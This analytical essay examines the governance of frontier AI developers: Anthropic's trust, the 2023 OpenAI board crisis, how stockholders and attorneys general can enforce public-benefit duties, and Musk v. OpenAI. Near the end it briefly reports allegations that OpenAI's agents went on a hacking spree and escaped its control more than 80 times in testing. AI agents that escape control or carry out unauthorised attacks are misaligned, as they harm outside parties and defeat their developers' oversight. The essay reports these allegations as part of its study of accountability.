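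There is a good case, then, for setting a fixed limit on catastrophic risks, or for ranking safety above profit as OpenAI's rule does. But a fixed limit might block a release that nearly everyone would consider worth the risk, and somebody would still have to choose the limit.

### Trustees for people who never agreed

Anthropic's answer is to have representatives act for the public. Someone can look after the interests of people who cannot consent, as a guardian does for a young child. Blair and Stout compare directors to trustees, whom the law permits to act for beneficiaries with conflicting interests. If Anthropic's trustees can replace a director who might otherwise have given outsiders a weight of 0.4, that director has some reason to give them 0.6.

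This is a good reply to the claim that a company can protect only the people who bargain with it. But unlike a guardian, who knows which child to protect, the trustees represent a public whose members disagree. Someone with an incurable disease may want a release that a healthy person would delay. The public also did not choose the trustees and cannot replace them. And the trustees do not act for outsiders alone, since stockholders' returns are part of the balance they oversee. A trustee who considered 0.4 a responsible weight could leave the first director in place.

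### Contributors also live in the world at risk

An AI catastrophe would also harm the company's employees and investors, who have families and many of whom care about strangers. Bratton cites an argument by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, taking externalities into account, rather than the market value of their shares. In the example, if contributors minded a loss to outsiders more than half as much as a loss of their own, they would prefer to wait, and a board that served only them would wait.

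Self-interest alone is much less reliable. An engineer who would accept an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death for $10,000 will favour an early release that adds that much risk to everyone's life, including her own, but also adds $1 million to the value of her stock. A stranger on another continent faces the same danger but gets no stock. Contributors and outsiders can therefore want different things even when a catastrophe would harm them equally. People not yet born, none of whom are contributors, also bear some of the risk.

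Contributors may also judge the danger differently from the public. Someone who thinks advanced AI is fairly safe has more reason to invest in a developer than someone who expects a disaster. Some researchers do join a developer because they are worried, but a vote among contributors is still a poor substitute for asking the public.

### Harm that returns as liability or regulation

A company that injures outsiders may have to pay for it. If courts made the developer pay for more than half of the harm in the example, waiting would become the more profitable choice. At 60%, an early release would leave contributors with 25 and waiting would leave them with 27. A board concerned only with contributors would then have a financial reason to protect everyone else. Liability can work well for common harms that victims can prove, such as a leak of private data.

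Liability is a weak deterrent to catastrophes. Blair explains that under limited liability, investors can lose what they put into a company but not their other property. Suppose a developer is worth 2,000 and releasing a model early has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 25,000 in harm. The developer cannot pay more than 2,000, so its expected bill is 2 instead of 25. Waiting reduces the chance to 1 in 5,000 and the expected bill to 0.4. After subtracting the expected bill, contributors end up with 38 if they release the model early and 29.6 if they wait, so the threat of ruin hardly affects their choice.

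Regulation can prevent harm. In Blair's summary, the Delaware judge Leo Strine argued that the public should not count on directors to act in society's interest, and that government must stop companies from pushing the costs of recklessness onto others. After the Second World War, Adolf Berle believed that government had largely done this. Bratton recounts how confidence in both regulators and managers fell during the economic troubles of the 1970s.

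Anthropic said it changed its governance partly because it thought in 2023 that laws and social norms had not caught up with AI. The prospect of new rules may still encourage caution, but a single developer bears only part of their cost. If an accident leads to strict rules for the whole industry, a company with a fifth of the market may bear roughly a fifth of the expense while keeping all the profit from its early release. Blair and Stout cite a similar worry that a company exploiting its workers can make workers elsewhere less willing to commit themselves.

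### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about what justifies a board's power, which evidence about how companies behave cannot settle. If the board's power is justified because contributors agreed to it, as Blair and Stout argued, the public is not part of the team, and any duty to protect it needs another basis. If directors must instead answer to everyone who bears a risk that contracts cannot remove, the team includes the public, and contributors' consent is not enough to justify the board's power.

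Insurance would be a useful test of how much the choice matters in practice. If a developer had to insure outsiders against the full harm, and insurers charged exactly the expected cost, the premium would be 25 for an early release and 5 for waiting. Contributors would keep 15 if the developer released early and 25 if it waited, so even a board that served only them would wait. If no insurer would sell that much cover, that would suggest much of the risk stays with the public.

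A court could settle the narrower legal questions of whether people who face a small chance of a very large harm are "materially affected" before the harm occurs and, if they are, whether directors may ignore them. It would be harder to find out how much weight directors actually give these people. The most informative case would be one in which a board delayed a profitable release that endangered almost nobody except outsiders, even though its contributors wanted to go ahead.

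## Can a board hold out against people who can leave? OpenAI in November 2023

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the company's staff and its largest investor opposed the decision, and by the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but their opponents had exit power, the influence that contributors have when they can credibly threaten to leave and take what the firm needs with them.

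### From Friday to Tuesday

At the time, six people sat on the board of the nonprofit that managed OpenAI's business. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. If Sutskever sided with the outsiders, they could outvote Altman and Brockman four to two.

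Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls that either D'Angelo or the three outsiders together asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. In a memo to the board, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying", CBS News reports.

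On 16 November the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon the next day they dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. In public they said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in him. Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

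By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were campaigning for his return. Fried and Reiter recount an argument in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

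On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. That night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join Microsoft. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

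Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell some of their stock to outside investors. During the crisis, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering whether to value OpenAI's stock at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went through in February 2024 at an $80 billion valuation.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday, 21 November. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Altman's conditions for returning had included the removal of the old board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer. Some researchers had resigned over the weekend but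 came back, and Altman told staff in a message published by OpenAI that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

### What later evidence shows

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had hurried, given important stakeholders no notice and not let Altman respond to the board's concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

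More evidence came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026. Toner said the board dismissed Altman for a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both had learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Altman said that the launch was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

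The judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict in favor of OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not determine whether the directors had been right about Altman.

The role of safety in the board's decision is still disputed. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports, think the directors acted at least partly because they feared Altman was releasing products too hastily. Murati's testimony at the trial gives this some support. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

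These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors may have concluded that they could not oversee safety if the chief executive misled them about it, even without thinking any particular product was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument as a paid expert for Musk. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released one model without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer testified that, if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

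Neither body of evidence is neutral. WilmerHale reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers chose much of the trial evidence to help his case. But both point to distrust of Altman as the immediate cause of his firing, and neither shows that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous release.

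Microsoft's part in choosing the new board is clearer. Nadella acknowledged rejecting some candidates and approving others. He rejected Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of Gordon's ties to a competitor, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. Both statements can be true, because the old board held the votes but needed candidates Altman would accept to reach a settlement, and Altman was consulting Microsoft.

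### Why the threat worked

A contributor who dislikes a board's decision can accept it or leave. Let *A* be what the contributor loses by accepting the decision and *L* what they lose by leaving. They stay if

*L* > *A*

A board can hold out only if this is true of enough of the people the company cannot do without. The losses need not be financial. For example, an employee who admires the chief executive has a higher *A*, and one who would have to move her family has a higher *L*.

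Suppose an engineer at OpenAI expects to receive $10 million in stock over the next few years, which she would forfeit if she left. A rival would give her $4 million of its own stock, so leaving would cost her $6 million. She expects OpenAI's stock to lose a fifth of its value under a new chief executive, and to lose half if investors abandon the employee share sale.

| Situation | Loss from accepting (*A*) | Loss from leaving (*L*) | Choice |
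|---|---|---|---|
| Altman is gone, but the share sale continues | $2 million | $6 million | Stay |
| The share sale is in doubt | $5 million | $6 million | Stay |
| The share sale is in doubt and Microsoft matches her stock | $5 million | 0 | Leave |

The doubts about the share sale narrow the gap between staying and leaving, and Microsoft's offer then makes leaving the better choice. If investors had valued the stock at zero, she would have lost $10 million by accepting the decision and would have left even for the rival.

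Any stock she already owned would lose value whether she stayed or left, so it does not affect the choice in the table. But it did give her a reason to sign the letter, because Altman's return was the most likely way to save the sale.

Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI at once, whereas a rival might have hired a few dozen people that weekend. Microsoft calculated that matching the whole team's pay and unvested stock would cost about $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. The employees may not have known how generous the terms would be when they signed, but they knew that one of the world's richest companies wanted to hire them.

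Each signature also put pressure on those who had not signed. An engineer might happily work for a new chief executive alongside 769 colleagues, but not alongside 70 in a company whose stock was worthless. Signing required little commitment, because nobody had to leave unless the board refused. The 700 signatures are therefore weak evidence that 700 people thought the board was wrong about Altman. Sutskever, who had written the memo against him, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati, who also testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, signed too.

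Microsoft's offer also made it less attractive for the directors to let the company fail. Suppose they scored the possible outcomes by how well each would serve the mission:

- The staff accept a new chief executive: 70.
- The company collapses and its researchers scatter: 55.
- Altman returns under a new board: 50.
- The whole team carries on at Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's control: 30.

Before the offer, a board that held out could expect an outcome worth either 70 or 55, both better than the 50 it would get by giving in. A director could then reasonably say that destroying the company might serve the mission. After the offer, holding out would probably lead to 30, so giving in was the better choice.

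Toner's testimony supports this explanation. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and made the employees' threats much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella, however, said that the offer was made because employees were already planning to leave and he wanted to keep them from starting a new company or joining a competitor. He may well be right that some would have left anyway, but the offer made it much easier for all of them to leave together.

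### What was specific to OpenAI

Researchers whose skills are worth nearly as much at a rival do not need the protection of Blair and Stout's mediating board, and a board has little power over them. At OpenAI, these researchers therefore had more power over the board than any other contributors, though they needed its mediation least.

Computing power was not very specific to OpenAI either. OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's computers before it moved to Microsoft's in 2016, and it used Google's for a project to play the video game Dota 2. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. By 2023, however, OpenAI could not have replaced Microsoft quickly. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse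 OpenAI's work. Microsoft, by contrast, could have rented those servers to other customers.

Microsoft's investment fits the theory better, because OpenAI had already spent much of the money. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its right to approve mergers and structural changes did not help when the directors dismissed Altman. But it had negotiated rights to OpenAI's technology, which would have kept some of their value if the company had collapsed. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

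Some of the researchers' investment was still specific, though perhaps more to one another than to OpenAI. In Blair and Stout's example of four scientists developing a drug, a chemist who leaves alone may find years of work useless elsewhere. If all four leave together for a laboratory with the right equipment and the rights to the drug, they lose very little. Nadella had this in mind when he testified, "We wanted to hang on to the band." A board with strong leverage over each researcher can therefore have almost none over the whole team.

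The employees' unvested stock was also specific to OpenAI, since they would forfeit it by leaving. A company can use such stock to keep even people whose skills are easy to take elsewhere, but only until another company offers to replace what they would lose. In 2023, replacing it would have cost about $25 billion, which few companies besides Microsoft could have paid.

Employees' ability to leave gave them so much power at OpenAI because Microsoft supplied the company's computers, held rights to its technology and could afford to hire all its staff. This limits how far the episode applies to other companies. The board of a developer whose suppliers could not take over its research might be harder to overrule.

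### Failed mediation, a mission decision or overreach?

If a board's job is to keep contributors working together, OpenAI's did it badly. It did not warn Microsoft, its largest investor, gave employees hardly any explanation and did not foresee their reaction. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear reason from the directors, and called the affair "amateur city". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the board was too far removed from the daily business to sense how employees and Microsoft would respond, but a mediating board would at least have asked them.

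But the directors had never promised to mediate. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". The directors also had reason to worry that Altman would use any warning to organise resistance. McCauley testified that after the dismissal she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

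Good evidence supports the view that the board made a lawful decision based on the mission and that others then overpowered it. WilmerHale found that the dismissal was within the board's discretion, and Schizer testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. The directors gave in after Microsoft's offer, though no court had ruled against them. Microsoft, the company's main investor, then vetted their replacements. Nadella said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the challenge. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team.

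This view is weaker if the dismissal had little to do with the mission. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, so perhaps the board could have tried something less drastic, such as a formal investigation or new rules about what he had to report.

Fried and Reiter think the guardian directors overreached, partly because they risked the whole business over a breakdown of trust without a full inquiry. At least one director was prepared to see the business destroyed. Altman ended up with a board he liked better, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing ventures. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have let this happen.

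But the scare caused investors no lasting loss, as the price in the employee share sale showed within three months. Fried and Reiter also suggest that the directors owned little or no stock. That seems wrong about Sutskever, who had $4 billion of vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. His vote also fits poorly with the theory that superstakeholders push a company towards profit, because he voted that way despite the risk to his stake. His later signature fits the theory better, although he gave a different reason for it.

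The evidence best fits a lawful decision that the directors carried out badly and could not enforce. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees, but probably not enough, since Murati and Sutskever knew more than most about the case against Altman and both still signed the letter. Talking to Microsoft first might have helped more if it had kept Nadella from making the offer, but it might equally have prevented the directors from acting.

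### Exit power since 2023

Hiring everyone at OpenAI would now be much more expensive. Luciano-Adams reports that the company was worth $852 billion by May 2026, up from the earlier valuation of $80 billion. If the cost of matching employees' unearned stock had grown in proportion, it would have risen from $25 billion to about $266 billion. The true figure depends on how many people OpenAI has hired and how much stock it has given them, but no company could easily make Microsoft's offer again. OpenAI also has thousands of employees now, which makes it harder for them to act together.

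A small group can still leave, because skilled researchers remain highly mobile, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Fried and Reiter cite a January 2026 report of a wave of defections from Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab. If a model depends on 20 people, a rival needs to match only those 20 people's stock.

OpenAI has also moved towards letting employees sell stock more often. An engineer who has already sold some keeps that money whether she stays or leaves, so she has less reason to fight a board decision that might lower the share price, but she can also better afford to resign on principle. Employees who keep their stock have far more at stake than in 2023. Brockman's holding was worth almost $30 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

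Microsoft and OpenAI now have more reason to stay together. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft would lose a huge customer if it helped OpenAI's staff leave, as it offered to do in 2023. The same commitment could also make it harder for OpenAI to afford a pause in training, even if nobody threatens to leave.

Anthropic's listing has mixed effects on employees' leverage over the board. Employees can see within minutes how a board decision affects their stock's value, so an unpopular decision could provoke opposition quickly. They can also sell shares without waiting for a private sale. But they reportedly lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, which makes leaving more costly unless the competitor replaces those shares.

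Suppose the directors elected by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, and all seven founders threatened to resign. Each founder owns about $20 billion of stock. If their departure halved the share price, they would lose about $70 billion between them, and the people who bought shares in November would lose half their money. Altman apparently had no stake in OpenAI in 2023, so he had much less to lose. A threat by Anthropic's founders to wreck the company by leaving would therefore be less believable. But if the dismissal itself had already halved the share price, they would have little more to lose by leaving, and investors would have the same reason to want Amodei back that OpenAI's investors had to want Altman back.

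## Who can enforce a duty to balance?

Founders and engineers can pressure a board by threatening to resign. People outside the company can't make that threat, so their protection depends more on the courts. Suppose the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) release a profitable model against the advice of their safety staff. The public now faces a greater risk, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

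Members of the public cannot sue the directors for striking a bad balance, because under the PBC statute directors owe outsiders no duty based on the interests they are supposed to weigh. A hospital could sue the company under ordinary law if the model damaged its computers, but it could not sue beforehand on the ground that the board had given hospitals too little weight.

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

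In Delaware, only stockholders who together hold enough shares can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. A stockholder in an ordinary corporation can bring a derivative suit with a single share, but Open Casebook points out that the drafters of the public benefit corporation law added a minimum holding. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

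The founders' stock in Anthropic was worth about $140 billion at the offering price and made up roughly a tenth of the company, so the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion. Since 2% of that is about $28 billion, the lower threshold of $2 million applies to Anthropic. At $83 a share, this is 24,097 shares, which 2,000 people could reach by buying 13 each. OpenAI's for-profit company is not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2% to sue, or about $17 billion at the valuation reported in May 2026. Greg Brockman could sue alone with his stake of almost $30 billion, but very few other individuals could.

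Stockholders cannot avoid the threshold by claiming that the board injured them personally. The older version of the section, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only suits on the corporation's behalf, but the current version covers every kind of action to enforce the duty to balance.

A group of stockholders that wanted more caution could therefore sue Anthropic's directors fairly cheaply, but it would probably lose. It would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the decision. In the example, the safety staff's warning would help the stockholders a lot if the directors had never read it. But if they had read it, questioned the staff and released the model anyway, the warning would mostly show that they were informed.

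Stockholders who bring a derivative suit face further obstacles. They must normally have owned shares when the board made its decision, so campaigners cannot buy shares afterwards to challenge it. The stockholders must also first ask the board to sue, or show why asking would be pointless.

Directors might pay nothing even if a suit against them succeeds. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the rules on damages do not treat a director's failure to balance properly as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict. The company can therefore excuse its directors from paying. Stockholders could realistically hope for, at most, an order telling the board to stop or reconsider.

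There has been very little public litigation of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars doubt PBC statutes can hold directors accountable for betraying other stakeholders, because those stakeholders cannot sue and courts defer heavily to the board when stockholders do.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) seems unable to sue Anthropic's directors on its own over how they balance stakeholders' interests. Its one share carries no right to profits and has no market price, so it doesn't meet the threshold of 2% of the company or $2 million in value. The trustees would have to join other stockholders in a suit or, more simply, replace the directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company and easily meets the threshold, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to vote to sue themselves.

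### The report to stockholders

Stockholders can start judging whether a board is balancing properly by reading the report that section 366 requires the company to give them at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, how the board measures progress, the factual results by those measures, and the board's view of how well the company has done.

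Because the board chooses the measures, a developer could count safety papers and truthfully report a rise from 40 to 60 while cutting the time it spends testing each model. The law does not require an outside check or publication, although a company can commit itself to both in its charter or bylaws.

The ownership threshold applies only to suits over how the board balances interests, so someone with a few shares could probably sue over a missing report. A stock market listing adds another safeguard, because federal securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements that cost them money. This gives Anthropic good reason to make its safety claims accurate, but also a reason to keep them vague.

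### Harm to the rest of the economy

The PBC statute at least requires directors to consider outsiders. The Delaware Court of Chancery's April 2024 decision in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* shows that stockholders of an ordinary corporation can do little about harm it causes outside the company, even when they bear some of that harm themselves.

James McRitchie owned stock in Meta and, like most investors, in many other companies. He argued that Meta's directors had made its diversified stockholders poorer overall by pursuing the company's profit in ways that damaged the wider economy. Suppose an investor has $1,000 in an AI developer and $99,000 in the rest of the market. A hasty release raises the developer's stock by 5% but lowers everything else by 0.1%. The investor gains $50 on the developer but loses $99 elsewhere.

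Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case. He held that under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company and need not manage it for the benefit of their other investments. The directors in the example would therefore have met their legal duty to this investor even though their decision left her $49 worse off.

This is a reasonable rule for most businesses. Stockholders own different portfolios, and a board could hardly work out the effect of every decision on all of them. A director told to protect the whole market might also hesitate to take customers from a competitor. But the rule removes a potentially useful check on Alphabet or Meta, whose diversified investors would lose heavily if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy. At a PBC, stockholders could argue that the same losses fell on people "materially affected" by the company,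 but they would still have to overcome the deferential standard for balancing decisions.

### The trustees

Anthropic's trustees are supposed to make sure that its directors balance responsibly, so it matters who can make the trustees do their job. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the trust agreement allows the company to sue, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough.

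*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this "curious". Stockholders might well sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who permitted an unsafe but profitable strategy. If lax trustees allowed a release that raised Anthropic's value by 3%, stockholders would gain about $42 billion, and to sue they would have to ask a court to undo the release that produced the gain. The company is no more likely to sue, since its board approved the release and the trustees elect most of that board.

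Some stockholders, including many employees, care about safety. Whether they could sue would depend on how much stock the agreement requires. Even if it required only 1% of the company, they would need to hold about $14 billion of stock between them.

Because Anthropic named parties who can enforce the trust, a court probably has no reason to appoint anyone else. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they may not have that power over this trust if it is not charitable. Anthropic could fix much of the problem by amending the agreement to let an independent organisation that owns no stock in the company sue the trustees for neglecting the public.

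### The attorneys general

The state attorney general can enforce the duties of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Typically, only the attorney general and a nonprofit's own directors can sue over those duties. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a misuse of charitable assets or to remove the people responsible, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough. Rob Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and negotiated concessions on safety and charitable assets. Those concessions include the Foundation's control of the company and the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety decisions.

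State officials have often scrutinized OpenAI since then, but mostly not in their role as supervisors of charities. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company about the safety of ChatGPT's users, days after it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. In October, Texas sued the company and Sam Altman under consumer protection law, alleging that the chatbot often gave harmful advice and was addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

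The break-in at Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, brought in more states. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman in early August (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, they asked OpenAI to suspend only the hacking tests that prompted models to attempt complex attacks, until it could show that it had them under control. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers. Alabama followed with a subpoena that demanded, among other things, the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. That demand could frighten the employees an outside enforcer relies on for information.

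The two states that had negotiated the restructuring also opened investigations. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Baker reported in early November that Delaware had served one too (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

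In mid-November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company, accusing them of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order to remove the danger. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

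On its first page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but no charity law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, which would be central to a case about the mission. But California could have brought its unfair competition and nuisance claims against a company with no mission.

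This was probably a sensible choice. In a charity case, the state might have to prove that particular directors had breached their duties, and the directors could answer that they had used their judgment. A nuisance case is about the danger to the public, whatever the directors were thinking. The choice also means that the most important lawsuit so far over a frontier developer's safety depends little on the developer's unusual structure, and California could use the same laws against Anthropic or Google. Federal regulators can also act regardless of structure. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

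Public enforcers are also limited because they depend on the company for evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding the full range of incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

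Attorneys general are also usually elected, and their priorities can change with the next election. The agreements they negotiated may change too. Jesse Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to modify its agreements with them if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. Nobody outside government can normally force an attorney general to sue.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

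Elon Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce OpenAI's mission. He had given about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business. He later added Microsoft as a defendant.

Donors usually have no right to sue over how a charity uses an unrestricted gift. Musk therefore argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use the money for a specific purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called whether he was right "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in the meantime, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered a faster trial because of the public interest at stake. If the gifts had created a trust, she wrote, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip" towards Musk (Fortune, 2025).

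OpenAI (2025) asked the judge that October to dismiss the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, meaning no right to bring it, and that there was no trust to enforce. In January 2026 she refused, but she dismissed part of the case against Microsoft, according to the order published by FindLaw. Musk claimed to have donated on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear but sufficient for a trial, and that donating through an intermediary did not affect his standing.

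Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The main remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants had unfairly profited from his gifts. He sought more than $180 billion in damages, according to Capital Brief, and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the conversion.

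The nine jurors took only two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They found that he had three years to sue and had known since 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict on 18 May 2026.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit appeals court, according to The Decoder (2026). The appeal looks difficult. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge considered the date on which the time limit for suing expired to be a question of fact, on which the jury had substantial evidence. Appeal courts seldom overturn such findings. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a breach was strong and that the jury had made no finding on it. He is right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI of abandoning its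 mission, but it did not support the accusation either.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a poor model for protecting a mission. It required a donor who could point to specific conditions on a gift and pay for years of litigation. The time limit for suing is an even bigger problem when a company changes gradually. Musk lost because he sued too late, although OpenAI did not complete the process he challenged until October 2025. Someone who sues over the first small step may have too little evidence of harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious.

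### Proposals for stronger enforcement

In her November 2026 report, part of which covers ways to enforce the mission, Lévesque found that AI companies put their financial interests first whatever their structure. If she is right, the stockholders who can enforce the duty under Delaware law have much the same incentives as the company.

One way to make the duty easier to enforce is to make it more precise. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* describes Delaware's law as full of loopholes and calls for PBCs to have specific, measurable goals with deadlines. A court could more easily decide whether a company had kept a promise to give outside testers 60 days with every new model than whether a release was good for humanity. But companies might promise only what they already planned to do, or keep following a test after it had stopped being useful. Publishing the goals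 and having an outsider check them would help with the first problem. Delaware already permits both, so a legislature would only have to make them compulsory.

Other reforms would change who can sue. Lowering the ownership threshold would matter at OpenAI, where suing requires a stake worth billions of dollars, but would make little difference at Anthropic. A bolder reform would let people affected by a company sue its directors over how they balance stakeholders' interests. This would give the public its own remedy, but there are serious objections to it.

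The first problem with letting everyone affected sue is abuse. If an AI developer affects nearly everyone on earth, nearly everyone could sue it, including its competitors. Musk's case against OpenAI shows this is a realistic concern. He may sincerely have believed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but he also owned a rival, and a victory would have crippled OpenAI. Even a weak case can reveal a company's secrets, take up its executives' time and delay a product.

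Wider rights to sue could also make boards timid. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year but cause 50 deaths through bad advice. If the board releases it, the families of the 50 know whom to blame. If the board delays for a year, 1,000 people die of diseases they already had, and their families may never learn that a model could have helped. Directors who feared lawsuits would have a good reason to delay, even though delay would result in 950 more deaths. At present, stockholders usually press for release, so some fear of being sued might improve decisions, but wider rights to sue could create too much fear or too little.

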